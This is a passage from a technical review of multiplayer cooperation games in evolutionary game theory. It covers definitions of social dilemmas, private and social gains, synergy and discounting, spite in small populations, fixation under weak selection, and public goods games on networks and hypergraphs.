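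Longer lists work the same way. Raising x shifts probability from groups with few cooperators to groups with many, so the average moves through the positive and negative stretches of the list in order. A short or weak stretch may not change the sign of the average, but averaging can't produce a stretch that isn't in the list.

For the formal argument, divide g(x) by (1−x)^(n−1) and write y = x/(1−x) for the ratio of cooperators to defectors. The result is

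Σ C(n−1, k) G_k y^k, summed from k = 0 to n−1.

The binomial coefficients are positive, so the coefficients of this polynomial have the same signs as the gains. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive roots equals the number of sign changes in the coefficients or is smaller by an even number. Peña and colleagues derive this and several related properties from the theory of Bernstein polynomials, which include g(x). If the gains rise steadily along the list, g(x) rises steadily too, and if they rise to a single peak and then fall, g(x) has a single peak.

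The signs of the gains determine the outcome completely if they change at most once. If they go from negative to positive and back to negative, cooperation can persist only if the highest value of g(x) is positive, as it is in the threshold game when costs are low. If the signs start positive and change three times, neither full defection nor full cooperation is stable, and there can be one or two stable mixtures of the two.

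### When defection sometimes pays but there is no dilemma

A list can also begin and end with positive gains and have a negative one in between. Peña and Nöldeke give a three-player example:

| Cooperating co-players, k | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, C_k | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Defect, D_k | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Gain from switching, G_k | 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

A player with exactly one cooperating co-player does better to defect. But if each co-player cooperates with probability x, the average gain from cooperating instead of defecting is g(x) = 1 − 2.5x + 2x². This never falls below 0.21, so players who don't know what the others will do are better off on average cooperating. Full cooperation is both the only ESS and the social optimum, so this game is not a social dilemma.

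This would change if the loss in the middle were larger, with G_1 below −√(1 × 0.5), or about −0.71. If G_1 were −0.8, for example, a mixture with 46% cooperators would be stable, and only a population that started with more than 70% cooperators would reach full cooperation.

The conclusion also depends on random grouping. If the same three people keep facing each other and can see what the others do, they can get stuck with one cooperator and two defectors. The cooperator would lose 1 by defecting, and each defector would lose 0.25 by cooperating. The three earn 3 in total, compared with 6 if all cooperated. The ESS concept used here leaves out such outcomes because they require players to settle into different roles. Someone modelling a fixed committee should therefore also look for equilibria in which members behave differently.

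### Private, external and social gains

To compare an equilibrium with the social optimum, we need to know how a switch to cooperation affects the whole group. Peña and Nöldeke call G_k the private gain. The external gain, H_k, is the change in the co-players' total payoff. It consists of the effects on the k co-players who cooperate and the n−1−k who defect:

H_k = k(C_k − C_(k−1)) + (n−1−k)(D_(k+1) − D_k).

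The social gain, S_k = G_k + H_k, is the change in the total payoff of the group. In the running example the gains are:

| Game | Private gains, G_0 to G_4 | External gains, H_0 to H_4 | Social gains, S_0 to S_4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.4 each | 2.4 each | 2 each |
| Snowdrift | 0.5, −0.25, −0.17, −0.125, −0.1 | 4, 0.25, 0.17, 0.125, 0.1 | 4.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Threshold | −0.2, −0.2, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | −0.2, −0.2, 4.8, −0.2, −0.2 |

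Averaging the private gains over random groups gives g(x), which determines whether cooperation spreads. Averaging the social gains gives s(x), the slope of the population's average payoff. The difference s(x) − g(x) is the average external gain, h(x), which is positive in any mixed population if C is cooperative.

At a stable mixture, g(x) is zero, so s(x) equals h(x) and is positive. A little more cooperation would therefore raise the average payoff. In the snowdrift game, where 26% of players cooperate at the stable mixture, one player's switch to cooperation would raise the four co-players' total payoff by an average of 1.34. In the threshold game, where 76% cooperate, it would raise it by 0.8. Players have no incentive to switch because these gains go to their co-players.

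Peña and Nöldeke use a second argument to show that the average payoff is lower at every share of cooperators below a stable mixture, however far below. At the mixture, cooperators and defectors earn the same. With fewer cooperators in the population, neither type can earn more than that, because having fewer cooperating co-players never helps anyone. At least one type earns less, so the average payoff falls. By the same argument, full cooperation is the social optimum whenever it is an ESS. If nobody cooperates at an ESS, there is too little cooperation, because everyone would be better off if all cooperated.

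So an ESS never has more cooperation than the optimum, and it has less unless both are at full cooperation. In all three games of the running example, the stable shares of cooperators are below the optimal ones.

The result would not hold if the condition were weakened to require only that co-players gain in total. Peña and Nöldeke show this with a three-player game in which a cooperator gets 0, 1 or 1.1 and a defector gets 1, 2 or 1 when zero, one or two co-players cooperate. When a second player joins a lone cooperator, the first cooperator's payoff rises from 0 to 1, but the remaining defector's falls from 2 to 1. Full cooperation is an ESS in this game and gives each player 1.1, but players would average about 1.15 if only 35% of them cooperated.

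### When full cooperation is not the best outcome

Full cooperation is the social optimum if no social gain is negative, as in the linear and snowdrift games. If the last social gain is negative, as in the threshold game, full cooperation is not optimal because the group would do better with one defector. When neither rule applies, a modeller has to compare the average payoffs directly. In the all-or-nothing threshold game, for example, the first four contributions have negative social gains, but the fifth has a gain of 4.8, which is large enough to make full cooperation optimal.

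In a public goods game, the social gain is the increase in everyone's benefit minus the increase in total cost. Full cooperation is therefore always optimal if the total cost doesn't rise as more people contribute. For example, full cooperation is optimal when drivers share the work of clearing the road, but not in the volunteer's dilemma, where each helper bears the full cost.

Even a two-player prisoner's dilemma can have an optimum below full cooperation. Suppose two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. A mixed pair then earns 5 in total, which is more than the 4 that two cooperators earn. The average payoff is highest, at 2.125, when each player cooperates with probability 0.75.

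Measures that promote cooperation can therefore produce too much of it. If cooperators met only other cooperators, the threshold population in the running example would reach full cooperation but earn slightly less than it could in random groups with 91% cooperators.

### Stricter and broader definitions

Researchers disagree about which games count as social dilemmas. The definitions in the next table all require that players earn more under full cooperation than under full defection, and differ in what else they require. I list them from the strictest to the broadest, as Peña and Nöldeke report them:

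| Additional requirement | Linear, r = 3 | Snowdrift | Threshold | Three-player example above | Linear, r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawes (1980): defecting pays more whatever the others do | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Peña and Nöldeke: C is cooperative, and some ESS is not the optimum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Płatkowski (2017): co-players never lose, and defecting sometimes pays more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
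| Nowak (2012): defecting sometimes pays more, or defectors earn more in mixed groups | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column shows that whether a game counts as a social dilemma can depend on which payoffs the definition compares. With r = 6 and five players, a player always earns more by contributing than by defecting, but defectors still earn more than the cooperators in their own group. Nowak's definition therefore counts this game as a social dilemma, even though self-interested players would all contribute and reach the best outcome.

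*Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) attributes to Dawes the condition that defectors outperform cooperators in any mixed group. The snowdrift game meets that condition but not the one in the table, which compares a player's own two options. A citation of Dawes for the definition of a social dilemma may therefore refer to either condition.

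Broom and colleagues call a game a "social dilemma" only if defectors always earn more than cooperators in a mixed group and switching to defection always raises a player's payoff. If these conditions hold only in some cases, they call the game a "relaxed" social dilemma. In groups of five, the linear game with r = 3 is a full social dilemma, while the snowdrift and threshold games are relaxed ones.

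In 2004, Kerr and colleagues compared three definitions of altruism, which differ in who must benefit. Peña and Nöldeke express them in terms of payoffs: depending on the definition, a player's switch to cooperation must raise the payoff of each co-player, the total payoff of the co-players, or the total payoff of the group. Kerr and colleagues required a strict increase in every case. The linear game meets all three definitions, the snowdrift game meets only the one about the co-players' total, and the threshold game meets none because most contributions benefit nobody. If payoffs may also stay unchanged, all three games meet the definition about individual co-players. This weaker version is close to Peña and Nöldeke's second condition.

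Under a strict definition like Dawes's, the predicted outcome doesn't depend on what players expect of each other, but the definition excludes the snowdrift and threshold games, in which self-interest also leaves people worse off than necessary. Broad definitions are easy to check because they don't require finding an equilibrium, and they draw attention to temptations that may matter in a fixed group. Defectors' advantage within mixed groups can also decide the outcome in small populations. Hauert and McAvoy show that if everyone in a population plays in the same group, defection spreads even when contributing would raise a player's own payoff. For large populations with randomly formed groups, though, Peña and Nöldeke's definition seems the most useful, because it separates games with a bad stable outcome from games without one.

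### Groups of different sizes

In a group of fixed size, an additional cooperator always replaces a defector. When group size varies, a cooperator can also join without anyone leaving, which may not benefit the other members. Broom and colleagues therefore also require that an additional defector never makes anyone better off. They impose no such condition on additional cooperators, who may bring both benefits and costs.

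Social dilemmas can be divided into two types. In a commons dilemma, adding a cooperator to the group never benefits anyone. For example, a herder who grazes few animals still takes some of the grass. All other dilemmas are public goods dilemmas, which are "pure" if adding a cooperator never harms anyone and "partial" otherwise. The linear game is pure, and so are the snowdrift and threshold games if each person's benefit doesn't shrink as the group grows.

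The fund with halving returns from the first section, where successive contributions produce 8, 4, 2 and so on, is only a partial social dilemma. Suppose a sixth person joins a group of five and contributes. If one of the five was already contributing, everyone's share rises from 1.6 to 2. If two were already contributing, everyone's share falls from 2.4 to 2.33, because the newcomer adds 2 to the fund and takes out 2.33.

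A group can gain or lose one cooperator, or gain or lose one defector. A player could rank the current group and these four alternatives in 120 orders, but only 11 satisfy the conditions of Broom and colleagues. They use these rankings to compare dilemmas that look alike when group size is fixed.

### Benefits that speed up or level off

Linear benefits may be rare outside the laboratory. Hauert and McAvoy quote a review by Archetti and Scheuring that found no reports of linear public goods except in artificial experiments. Yeast cells, for example, release an enzyme that breaks down material around them into food. Hauert and colleagues point out that the first cell's contribution may be vital for survival, while more food is worthless once the cells have enough. In other reactions, doubling the enzyme more than doubles the output.

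If every contributor pays the same cost c, the private gain is the increase in each member's benefit minus c. The shape of the benefit therefore limits the possible kinds of game:

- If each contribution adds less than the one before (a concave benefit), the game is a prisoner's dilemma at high costs, a snowdrift game at intermediate costs and no dilemma at low costs.
- If each contribution adds more than the one before (a convex benefit), the intermediate case is a stag hunt instead.
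- If the additions first grow and then shrink (a sigmoid, or S-shaped, benefit), all of these kinds are possible, and so is the stagdrift game.

The gradual threshold from the previous section has a sigmoid benefit: successive contributions add 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 to each member's benefit. There is no dilemma if contributing costs less than 0.05, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if it costs more than 0.5. In between, the net gain from contributing is negative, then positive, then negative again as the number of other contributors rises. This is the sign pattern of a stagdrift game, but cooperation can survive only at costs below about 0.29. At a cost of 0.4, for example, cooperation dies out, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma.

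Where the benefit rises most steeply also matters. At a cost of 0.1, the game is a snowdrift game if successive contributions add 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, because the early contributions each add more than 0.1. It is a stag hunt if they add 0.05, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2.

### Synergy and discounting

Hauert and colleagues give a general treatment of funds like those with halving and doubling returns, where the first contribution produces b and each later one w times as much as the one before. They speak of discounting if w is below 1 and of synergy if it is above 1, while w = 1 gives the linear game. With equal division, the gains are

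G_k = bw^k/n − c.

These gains rise or fall steadily, so the signs of the first and last are enough to identify the game. If they differ, the single interior rest point is

x* = [1 − (cn/b)^(1/(n−1))]/(1 − w).

For five players and c = 1, the formula gives the same rest points as the first section for halving returns (b = 8, w = 0.5) and doubling returns (b = 1, w = 2).

Group size alone can change the kind of game. In the fund with halving returns, if there are two players, the first contributor gains 3 and the second gains 1, so both contribute and there is no dilemma. Groups of three to seven play a snowdrift game. With eight or more players, even the first contributor gets back no more than they paid, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With 16 or more, full cooperation costs slightly more than it produces, so contributing is no longer cooperative in Peña and Nöldeke's sense.

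Under synergy, larger groups can instead turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the fund with doubling returns, the last of two contributors only breaks even, but the last of three makes a profit. Hauert and colleagues mistakenly write that stag hunts occur below a critical group size and that defection dominates above it, but their own inequality gives the opposite order.

Competition among defectors for the benefit can also change the kind of game. In an extension of the model, each additional defector multiplies a defector's payoff by a factor u below 1. With three players, c = 1, b = 2.7 and w = 0.9, the gains from switching to cooperation without this competition are −0.1, −0.19 and −0.27 when zero, one and two co-players cooperate, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With u = 0.3, the middle gain rises to 0.44, because a defector who shares a group with another defector gets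 little. The game is then a stagdrift game, with a critical mass of 11% cooperators and a stable mixture of 76% cooperators.

### A multiplication factor that changes with the number of contributors

Hauert and McAvoy keep the shared fund of the linear game but let the multiplication factor change in equal steps, from r_1 with one contributor to r_n when everyone contributes. If i players contribute, the fund pays each member i·r(i)·c/n. The gains then change in equal steps too, and they cross zero at

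k* = (n−1)(n − r_1)/(2(r_n − r_1)).

For five players and c = 1, a factor that rises from 2 to 6 and one that falls from 6 to 2 give these gains:

| Cooperating co-players, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if r rises from 2 to 6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Gain if r falls from 6 to 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

With the rising factor, k* is 1.5, so a player gains by contributing if at least two co-players contribute, and the game is a stag hunt. Because the gains change in equal steps, the average gain depends only on the average number of cooperating co-players, which is 4x. This gives g(x) = −0.6 + 1.6x, which is zero at x = 0.375. A large population therefore behaves as if its members played a two-player stag hunt with gains of −0.6 and 1. Gokhale and Traulsen note that games with synergy and discounting cannot be meaningfully reduced to two players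 in this way.

With the falling factor, k* is 0.5, so contributing gives the higher payoff only if nobody else contributes. The gain from contributing changes sign as in a snowdrift game, and the population settles at 12.5% cooperators. But contributing fails the second condition for cooperation, because when the fifth player joins four contributors, the fund's total return falls from 12 to 10 and the payoff to each of the four falls from 1.4 to 1.0. The game is still a social dilemma, since the average payoff is 0.56 at the stable mixture and would be 1.56 at 62.5% cooperators. The general proof that an ESS never has too much cooperation doesn't cover this game, though, so a modeller has to compare the stable and optimal levels of cooperation directly.

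Contributing meets the second condition only if r_n is at least half of r_1. For example, a factor that falls from 6 to 3 gives a proper snowdrift game with one-sixth cooperators. In Hauert and McAvoy's main example, which has eight players and an average factor of 5, a stable mixture requires r to start above 8 and fall below 2, so the last contributor always harms the others. Synergy and discounting avoid this problem, since under discounting each further contribution adds less than the one before but never reduces the total.

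## Small populations and networks

The replicator equation assumes a very large, well-mixed population. But if a whole village shares one dam, everyone who competes with a contributor also benefits from the contribution. People who live side by side keep meeting and imitating the same few neighbours. In such cases, the payoffs C_k and D_k stay the same, but the probabilities of meeting k cooperators change.

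### Groups drawn from a small population

Suppose that i players in a population of Z cooperate. A cooperator's n−1 co-players come from the other Z−1 players, of whom i−1 cooperate. A defector's co-players come from Z−1 players of whom i cooperate. Since nobody can fill two places in a group, the binomial distribution no longer applies. The right one is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. A cooperator meets exactly k cooperators with probability

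C(i−1, k) C(Z−i, n−1−k) / C(Z−1, n−1),

and a defector does so with probability

C(i, k) C(Z−1−i, n−1−k) / C(Z−1, n−1).

For groups of five in a population of ten with five cooperators, the probabilities are:

| Cooperating co-players, k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a cooperator | 0.008 × 5 = 0.040 | 0.317 | 0.476 | 0.159 | 0.008 |
| For a defector | 0.008 | 0.159 | 0.476 | 0.317 | 0.040 |
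| Very large population | 0.0625 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.0625 |

A cooperator meets 1.78 other cooperators on average and a defector meets 2.22, because a cooperator can't be its own co-player. Weighting C_k and D_k by the probability of each group composition gives the average payoffs f_C and f_D.

In the linear game, only the average number of cooperating co-players matters. It is (n−1)(i−1)/(Z−1) for cooperators and (n−1)i/(Z−1) for defectors, so cooperators always have (n−1)/(Z−1) fewer. Each cooperating co-player is worth rc/n, and therefore

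f_C − f_D = rc/n − c − (rc/n)(n−1)/(Z−1) = c[(r/n)(Z−n)/(Z−1) − 1].

Cooperators earn more than defectors only if r exceeds n(Z−1)/(Z−n). With n = 5 and r = 6, this requires a population of more than 25. In a smaller population, defection spreads even though contributors get back 1.2 units for every unit they contribute.

The cause is spite, which Souza and colleagues trace to work by William Hamilton in 1970. By defecting, a player loses 0.2 and reduces the payoff of each of four co-players by 1.2, or 4.8 in total. The average loss across all Z−1 rivals is therefore 4.8/(Z−1). This is 0.2 in a population of 25, the same as the defector's own loss, but 0.53 in a population of ten, where the defector loses less than the average rival. Selection acts on relative payoffs, so it favours defection in the smaller population, even though a player who cared only about their own payoff would contribute.

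In all three games, a randomly chosen cooperator and defector belong to the same group with probability (n−1)/(Z−1), where n is the group size and Z the population size. If they do, the defector earns more by the amount of the cooperator's cost. If they are in separate groups, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is, on average, the gain from switching from defection to cooperation. In a large population the two rarely share a group, so the within-group difference has little effect on the average payoff difference between cooperators and defectors. When the whole population forms one group, they always share it, and defectors always earn more.

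The next table applies this to the running examples, which use groups of five, with ρ = 0.5 in the snowdrift game, and ρ = 0.2 and θ = 3 in the threshold game.

| Population size, Z | Linear: r must exceed | Snowdrift: selection pushes towards | Threshold: contributors earn more with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no value is enough | 0 cooperators | no number of contributors |
| 10 | 9 | 1 to 2 cooperators | 4 to 6 contributors |
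| 25 | 6 | 5 to 6 | 8 to 17 |
| 50 | 5.44 | 11 to 12 | 14 to 36 |
| Very large | 5 | 26% | 24% to 76% |

A lone cooperator in the snowdrift game does better than the defectors only if ρ is below (Z−n)/(Z−1). At ρ = 0.5 and n = 5, cooperation therefore can't start in a population of nine or fewer.

Souza and colleagues studied the snowdrift game with a threshold in a population of 50. With groups of 20, selection worked much as in an infinite population. When they kept the threshold at five and enlarged the groups from 10 to 20 and then 40, the range in which cooperators did better narrowed. As group size approaches population size, that range disappears, whatever the benefit. In their example of an Amish church, the whole community takes part, so the model predicts that spite would prevent cooperation. Souza and colleagues suggest this may be why such communities often enforce participation.

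Pacheco and colleagues found the same effect in their n-person stag hunt, where the return keeps growing above the threshold. According to *Dying to cooperate*, selection can reverse direction when the population is the same size as the group. A milder change appears in populations larger than the group. With groups of five, a threshold of three and r = 6, a very large population reaches full cooperation once it passes the critical mass, but selection takes a population of 20 only as far as 17 or 18 contributors.

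When players choose how much to invest, spite lowers the amount. Molina and Earn show that the benefit of investing a little more is then weighted by (Z−n)/(Z−1). In the earlier example with the benefit function 2√t, the investment at the rest point falls from 0.2 in a very large population to 0.14 in a population of 25 and 0.06 in a population of ten. They also prove that for any population size, there are benefit and cost functions for which a rare mutant earns less than the residents but is still more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, so no population is large enough to make the infinite model reliable for every game.

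### Fixation and weak selection

Without mutation, a finite population always ends up with only cooperators or only defectors, even if selection maintains a mixture for a long time. Modellers therefore often calculate the fixation probability, the chance that one cooperator's descendants or imitators take over a population of defectors. If payoffs had no influence, each of the Z players would be equally likely to found the eventual population, so the probability would be 1/Z. Selection favours the fixation of cooperation if the probability is higher than 1/Z.

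The exact value depends on how players update their strategies. Under pairwise comparison, a player compares payoffs with another player and copies them with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other player's payoff minus their own. The selection strength β determines how much payoffs matter. The fixation probability of a cooperator is then

φ_C = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(β Σ [f_D(i) − f_C(i)])),

where the inner sum runs from i = 1 to j and the outer sum from j = 1 to Z−1.

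Under weak selection, β is close to zero and payoffs only slightly bias a largely random process. The usual justification is that many things besides one game affect who reproduces or gets imitated. The formula then simplifies to

φ_C ≈ 1/Z + (β/Z²) Σ (Z−i)[f_C(i) − f_D(i)], summed from i = 1 to Z−1.

In the linear game with n = 5, r = 6, c = 1 and β = 0.01, a cooperator's fixation probability is 0.0985 in a population of ten, slightly below the neutral 0.1. In a population of 100 it is 0.0108, slightly above the neutral 0.01. With β = 1, the probability is 0.015 in the population of ten and 0.14 in the population of 100.

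The factor Z−i gives more weight to states with few cooperators, because a single mutant's descendants have to pass through those first. Another criterion compares the chance that one cooperator takes over a population of defectors with the chance that one defector takes over a population of cooperators. If mutations are rare, the strategy with the higher chance is more common in the long run. Under weak selection, this criterion gives all states equal weight.

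In a very large well-mixed population, both criteria reduce to sums of the gains from switching. Fixation of a single cooperator beats the neutral chance if nG_0 + (n−1)G_1 + … + G_(n−1) is positive. Cooperation is more common in the long run if the plain sum G_0 + G_1 + … + G_(n−1) is positive. For groups of five, this gives:

| Game | A cooperator's fixation beats 1/Z if | Cooperation is more common if |
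|---|---|---|
| Linear | r > 5 | r > 5 |
| Snowdrift | ρ < 0.57 | ρ < 0.44 |
| Threshold, θ = 2 | ρ < 0.27 | ρ < 0.20 |
| Threshold, θ = 3 | ρ < 0.20 | ρ < 0.20 |
| Threshold, θ = 4 | ρ < 0.13 | ρ < 0.20 |

In the snowdrift game with ρ = 0.5, selection helps a single cooperator take over, but defection is more common in the long run. The replicator equation has a stable equilibrium with 26% cooperators. The claim that selection "favours cooperation" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the criterion.

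### Why only the last return may matter

The location of the threshold has no effect in the table's last column. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, found a general reason. They let the multiplication factor r(i) depend in any way on the number i of contributors in the group. Under weak selection, rare mutation and pairwise comparison, cooperation is more common than defection if

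r(n) > n(Z−1)/(Z−n).

Only the factor under full cooperation matters. Each member receives a benefit B_i when i players contribute. Summing the payoff differences over all states of the population counts each increase B_(k+1) − B_k equally often, apart from a correction for small populations. The intermediate values therefore cancel, leaving only the benefit under full cooperation to compare with the cost of contributing.

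Wang and colleagues confirmed the result by simulating 100 players in groups of five, where r(5) has to exceed 5.21. They used factors that change linearly, along a curve or in a single step. The result doesn't apply to the snowdrift game, where each worker's cost depends on how many others work. It also doesn't cover the stable mixtures that stronger selection can maintain, which do depend on the intermediate returns.

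### Two ways to put group games on a network

In a network model, each player occupies a node, and links join neighbours. In the most common version, every player organises a game with all their neighbours. If everyone has d neighbours, each group has n = d+1 members, and each player takes part in n games, the one they organise and the one each neighbour organises. Players therefore also share games with their neighbours' neighbours, and two neighbours meet in at least two games.

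The alternative is to specify the groups directly, as with committees or teams. Each group is a hyperedge, a link that can join more than two nodes. A network of hyperedges is a hypergraph. Each player belongs to m groups, and two players can share a single game.

Guo, Meng and Li (2025), in *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, compared the two versions of the linear game. They used death-birth updating, in which a random player dies, or gives up their strategy, and the neighbours compete for the vacant place in proportion to their fitness. For weak selection and large regular structures, where all players have the same number of links or groups, selection favours cooperation if

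r > n²/(n+2) when each player forms a group with their neighbours,

r > nm/(m+1) when the groups are hyperedges.

Both limits are below the well-mixed limit of n. For groups of five, r must exceed 3.57 in the neighbour-based version. In the hyperedge version, r must exceed 3.33 if each player belongs to two groups and 4.17 if each belongs to five.

Guo and colleagues conclude that hyperedges favour cooperation more than neighbour-based groups do, but they compare structures in which players have equally many neighbours. When each player has four neighbours, cooperation needs r above 3.57 in neighbour-based groups of five, and above 2 if each player belongs to two hyperedges of three. The smaller groups would make cooperation easier even in a well-mixed population. If group size stays at five, either structure can have the lower limit on r.

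### The linear game: the update rule decides

On a network, players with the same strategy end up next to each other simply because they copy their neighbours. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, give the size of this effect for weak selection on large regular networks. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability

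x(d−2)/(d−1) + 1/(d−1),

while for a defector's neighbour the probability is only x(d−2)/(d−1). With four neighbours and 20% cooperators, these probabilities are 47% and 13%.

This clustering doesn't guarantee cooperators an advantage. Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes with an immediate neighbour, who also profits from the cooperator's contributions. In the linear game, this exactly offsets the benefit of having more cooperators nearby. The cooperator is left with only the return on their own contribution, so cooperation spreads only if r exceeds n, as in a large well-mixed population. Under death-birth updating, the competitors are two steps apart and share fewer games, which lowers the limit to n²/(n+2). *Evolutionary dynamics of general group interactions in structured populations* (Li, Broom and colleagues, 2016) derives the same limit.

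These formulas come from pair approximation, which tracks how often neighbours have the same strategy but ignores larger patterns. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) says the method assumes an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for every player, and no triangles, where two neighbours of a player are also linked to each other. Triangles can make the formulas quite inaccurate. On a square grid where each player has eight neighbours, the formula would give a limit of 81/11, or 7.36, but the exact limit is 5.79, according to *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024).

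Wang and Su obtained exact conditions for any network under weak selection. They traced players' strategies backwards in time and calculated the average time for two players' lines of descent to meet. These coalescence times show how similar any two players are likely to be, and a computer can find them for a given network by solving a system of linear equations.

One example is a star, where a central hub is linked to many leaves. If payoffs are averaged over a player's games, selection favours cooperation on a large star when r exceeds 4. A leaf contributes to two groups, its own pair with the hub and the hub's large group. The hub's group shares the contribution among all leaves, so it gives the contributing leaf no advantage over the others. The pair returns rc/2 to the leaf, which exceeds the total cost of 2c only if r is above 4. Contributing to both groups then also increases the leaf's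 own payoff, so the star supports no more cooperation than self-interest would. Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the threshold to 2.67 under pairwise comparison and 1.82 under death-birth updating.

Wang and Su also checked all 12,111 connected networks with three to eight players. Under each of three update rules, the critical r was positive and no higher than 30 on more than 98% of them. The only networks on which cooperation never succeeded were those in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Every group on these networks contains the whole population, so the spite effect applies again. A limit of 30 is high, though, because contributors in a group of eight get back more than they put in once r exceeds 8.

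Real networks can even hinder cooperation. In an alliance network of 16 tribes in New Guinea, with an average of 7.25 neighbours, the critical r was between 13 and 17, depending on the update rule and how payoffs were added up, although a contributor to a group of average size would recover the full contribution at r = 8.25. Wang and Su acknowledge that evolution can hinder cooperation that rational individuals would choose, and that network structure alone can't explain cooperation in such societies.

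### The threshold game: a lower or a higher critical mass

Li and colleagues also studied the threshold game in which all n members must contribute. In a large well-mixed population, this game has a critical mass at every ρ below 1. On a regular network with death-birth updating, contributing spreads from any starting point if ρ is below 1/((n−1)(n−2)^(n−2)) and always dies out if ρ is above (n−2)/(n−1). Between these two values, there is a critical mass.

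For groups of five, these limits are 1/108 and 0.75. The next table adds the critical mass under pairwise comparison, calculated from the same neighbour probabilities.

| Cost-to-benefit ratio, ρ | Well-mixed | Network, pairwise comparison | Network, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 64% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 93% | 86% |
| 0.8 | 95% | contributing dies out | contributing dies out |

The network makes cooperation easier to start when costs are low and harder when they are high. Under death-birth updating, the effect reverses at ρ ≈ 0.45. Clustering helps contributors form complete groups, but a single defector causes every game they take part in to fail, including those organised by their neighbours. Contributors at the edge of a cluster bear the losses from these failures, while the defectors next to them lose nothing. Li and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that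 population structure always promotes cooperation.

### The snowdrift game: clustering can duplicate work

Li and colleagues mention one earlier case in which population structure harmed cooperation, the two-player snowdrift game, where grouping cooperators can waste some of their effort.

Suppose that each player has four neighbours and plays a separate two-driver game with each of them. With the neighbour probabilities above, the stable shares of cooperators are:

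| Cost-to-benefit ratio, ρ | Well-mixed | Network, pairwise comparison | Network, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 17% | 70% |

Under pairwise comparison updating, the network adds C_0 + C_1 − D_0 − D_1 to the comparison between cooperators and defectors. In the snowdrift game this equals b − 1.5c, so the network helps cooperation if ρ is below two-thirds and hurts it if ρ is above. Under death-birth updating, the network helps cooperation at every ρ below 1.

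In 2012, Marta Santos and colleagues studied the multiplayer snowdrift game on networks and found that stable cooperation was easier to reach when players had similar numbers of neighbours. Networks with large differences between players produced several interior equilibria, unlike a well-mixed population.

### Comparing the games on hypergraphs

Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, extended pair approximation to hypergraphs. For groups of three under death-birth updating, they give a condition for any payoffs C_k and D_k that tells whether a single cooperator's fixation probability exceeds the neutral value. Putting in the payoffs of the three games gives these limits:

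| Game, n = 3 | 2 groups per player | 4 groups per player | Very many groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | r > 2 | r > 2.4 | r > 3 |
| Snowdrift | ρ < 0.98 | ρ < 0.84 | ρ < 0.69 |
| Threshold, θ = 2 | ρ < 0.54 | ρ < 0.45 | ρ < 0.33 |
| Threshold, θ = 3 | ρ < 0.40 | ρ < 0.25 | ρ < 0.17 |

By this measure, structure helps cooperation in all three games, and it helps most when players belong to few groups. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that structure can harm cooperation in the threshold game when costs are high. That harm comes from defectors invading a population of cooperators, whereas a single cooperator's chance of taking over depends mainly on what happens while cooperators are rare.

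In the linear game, the critical r is nm/(m+1), which stays below n however many groups m a player joins. If cooperators instead give b to each co-player and get nothing back themselves, Sheng and colleagues find that b/c must exceed m, which can grow without limit. Both results require each co-player's benefit to exceed m times the cooperator's net cost. At the critical r in the linear game, a contributor's net cost is c/(m+1) and each co-player receives cm/(m+1), which is m times as much. The critical r stays bounded because contributors' own share of the return covers more of their cost as r approaches n.

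These limits depend on how the benefit changes with each additional contribution. If each contribution in a group of three produces half as much as the one before, the first has to produce at least 3.2 times its cost when players belong to two groups, and 4.2 times when they belong to very many. If each produces twice as much as the one before, these minimums fall to 0.93 and 1.64 times the cost.

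### Groups of different sizes in one population

People often belong to a pair in one setting and a larger team in another, so Llabrés and colleagues combined two-player and three-player games with shrinking or growing returns. If both games have shrinking returns, or both have growing ones, the combination behaves like a single game. If one has shrinking and the other growing returns, a large well-mixed population can have two stable states, one in which cooperators and defectors coexist and one in which everyone cooperates. Neither game produces this pair of states alone.

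Suppose that three quarters of games are pairs in which the second contribution produces half as much as the first. The rest are groups of three in which each contribution produces 1.8 times as much as the one before. In both, the first contribution produces 2.22 times its cost. With only the pairs, the population would settle at 20% cooperators. With only the groups of three, cooperation would need a critical mass of 20%. With the mixture, a population that starts below 84% cooperators settles at 18%, and one that starts above 84% reaches full cooperation.

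Llabrés and colleagues then simulated 2,400 players on hypergraphs, with pairwise comparison as the update rule. When all players belonged to the same number of groups, the results stayed close to those for a well-mixed population. They attribute this to the update rule and warn against generalising the result. When a few players, the hubs, belonged to many more groups than the rest, cooperation spread at lower returns. It spread most easily when the initial cooperators, 5% of the players, were hubs. When the initial cooperators were the least connected players, cooperation needed higher returns than in a well-mixed population.

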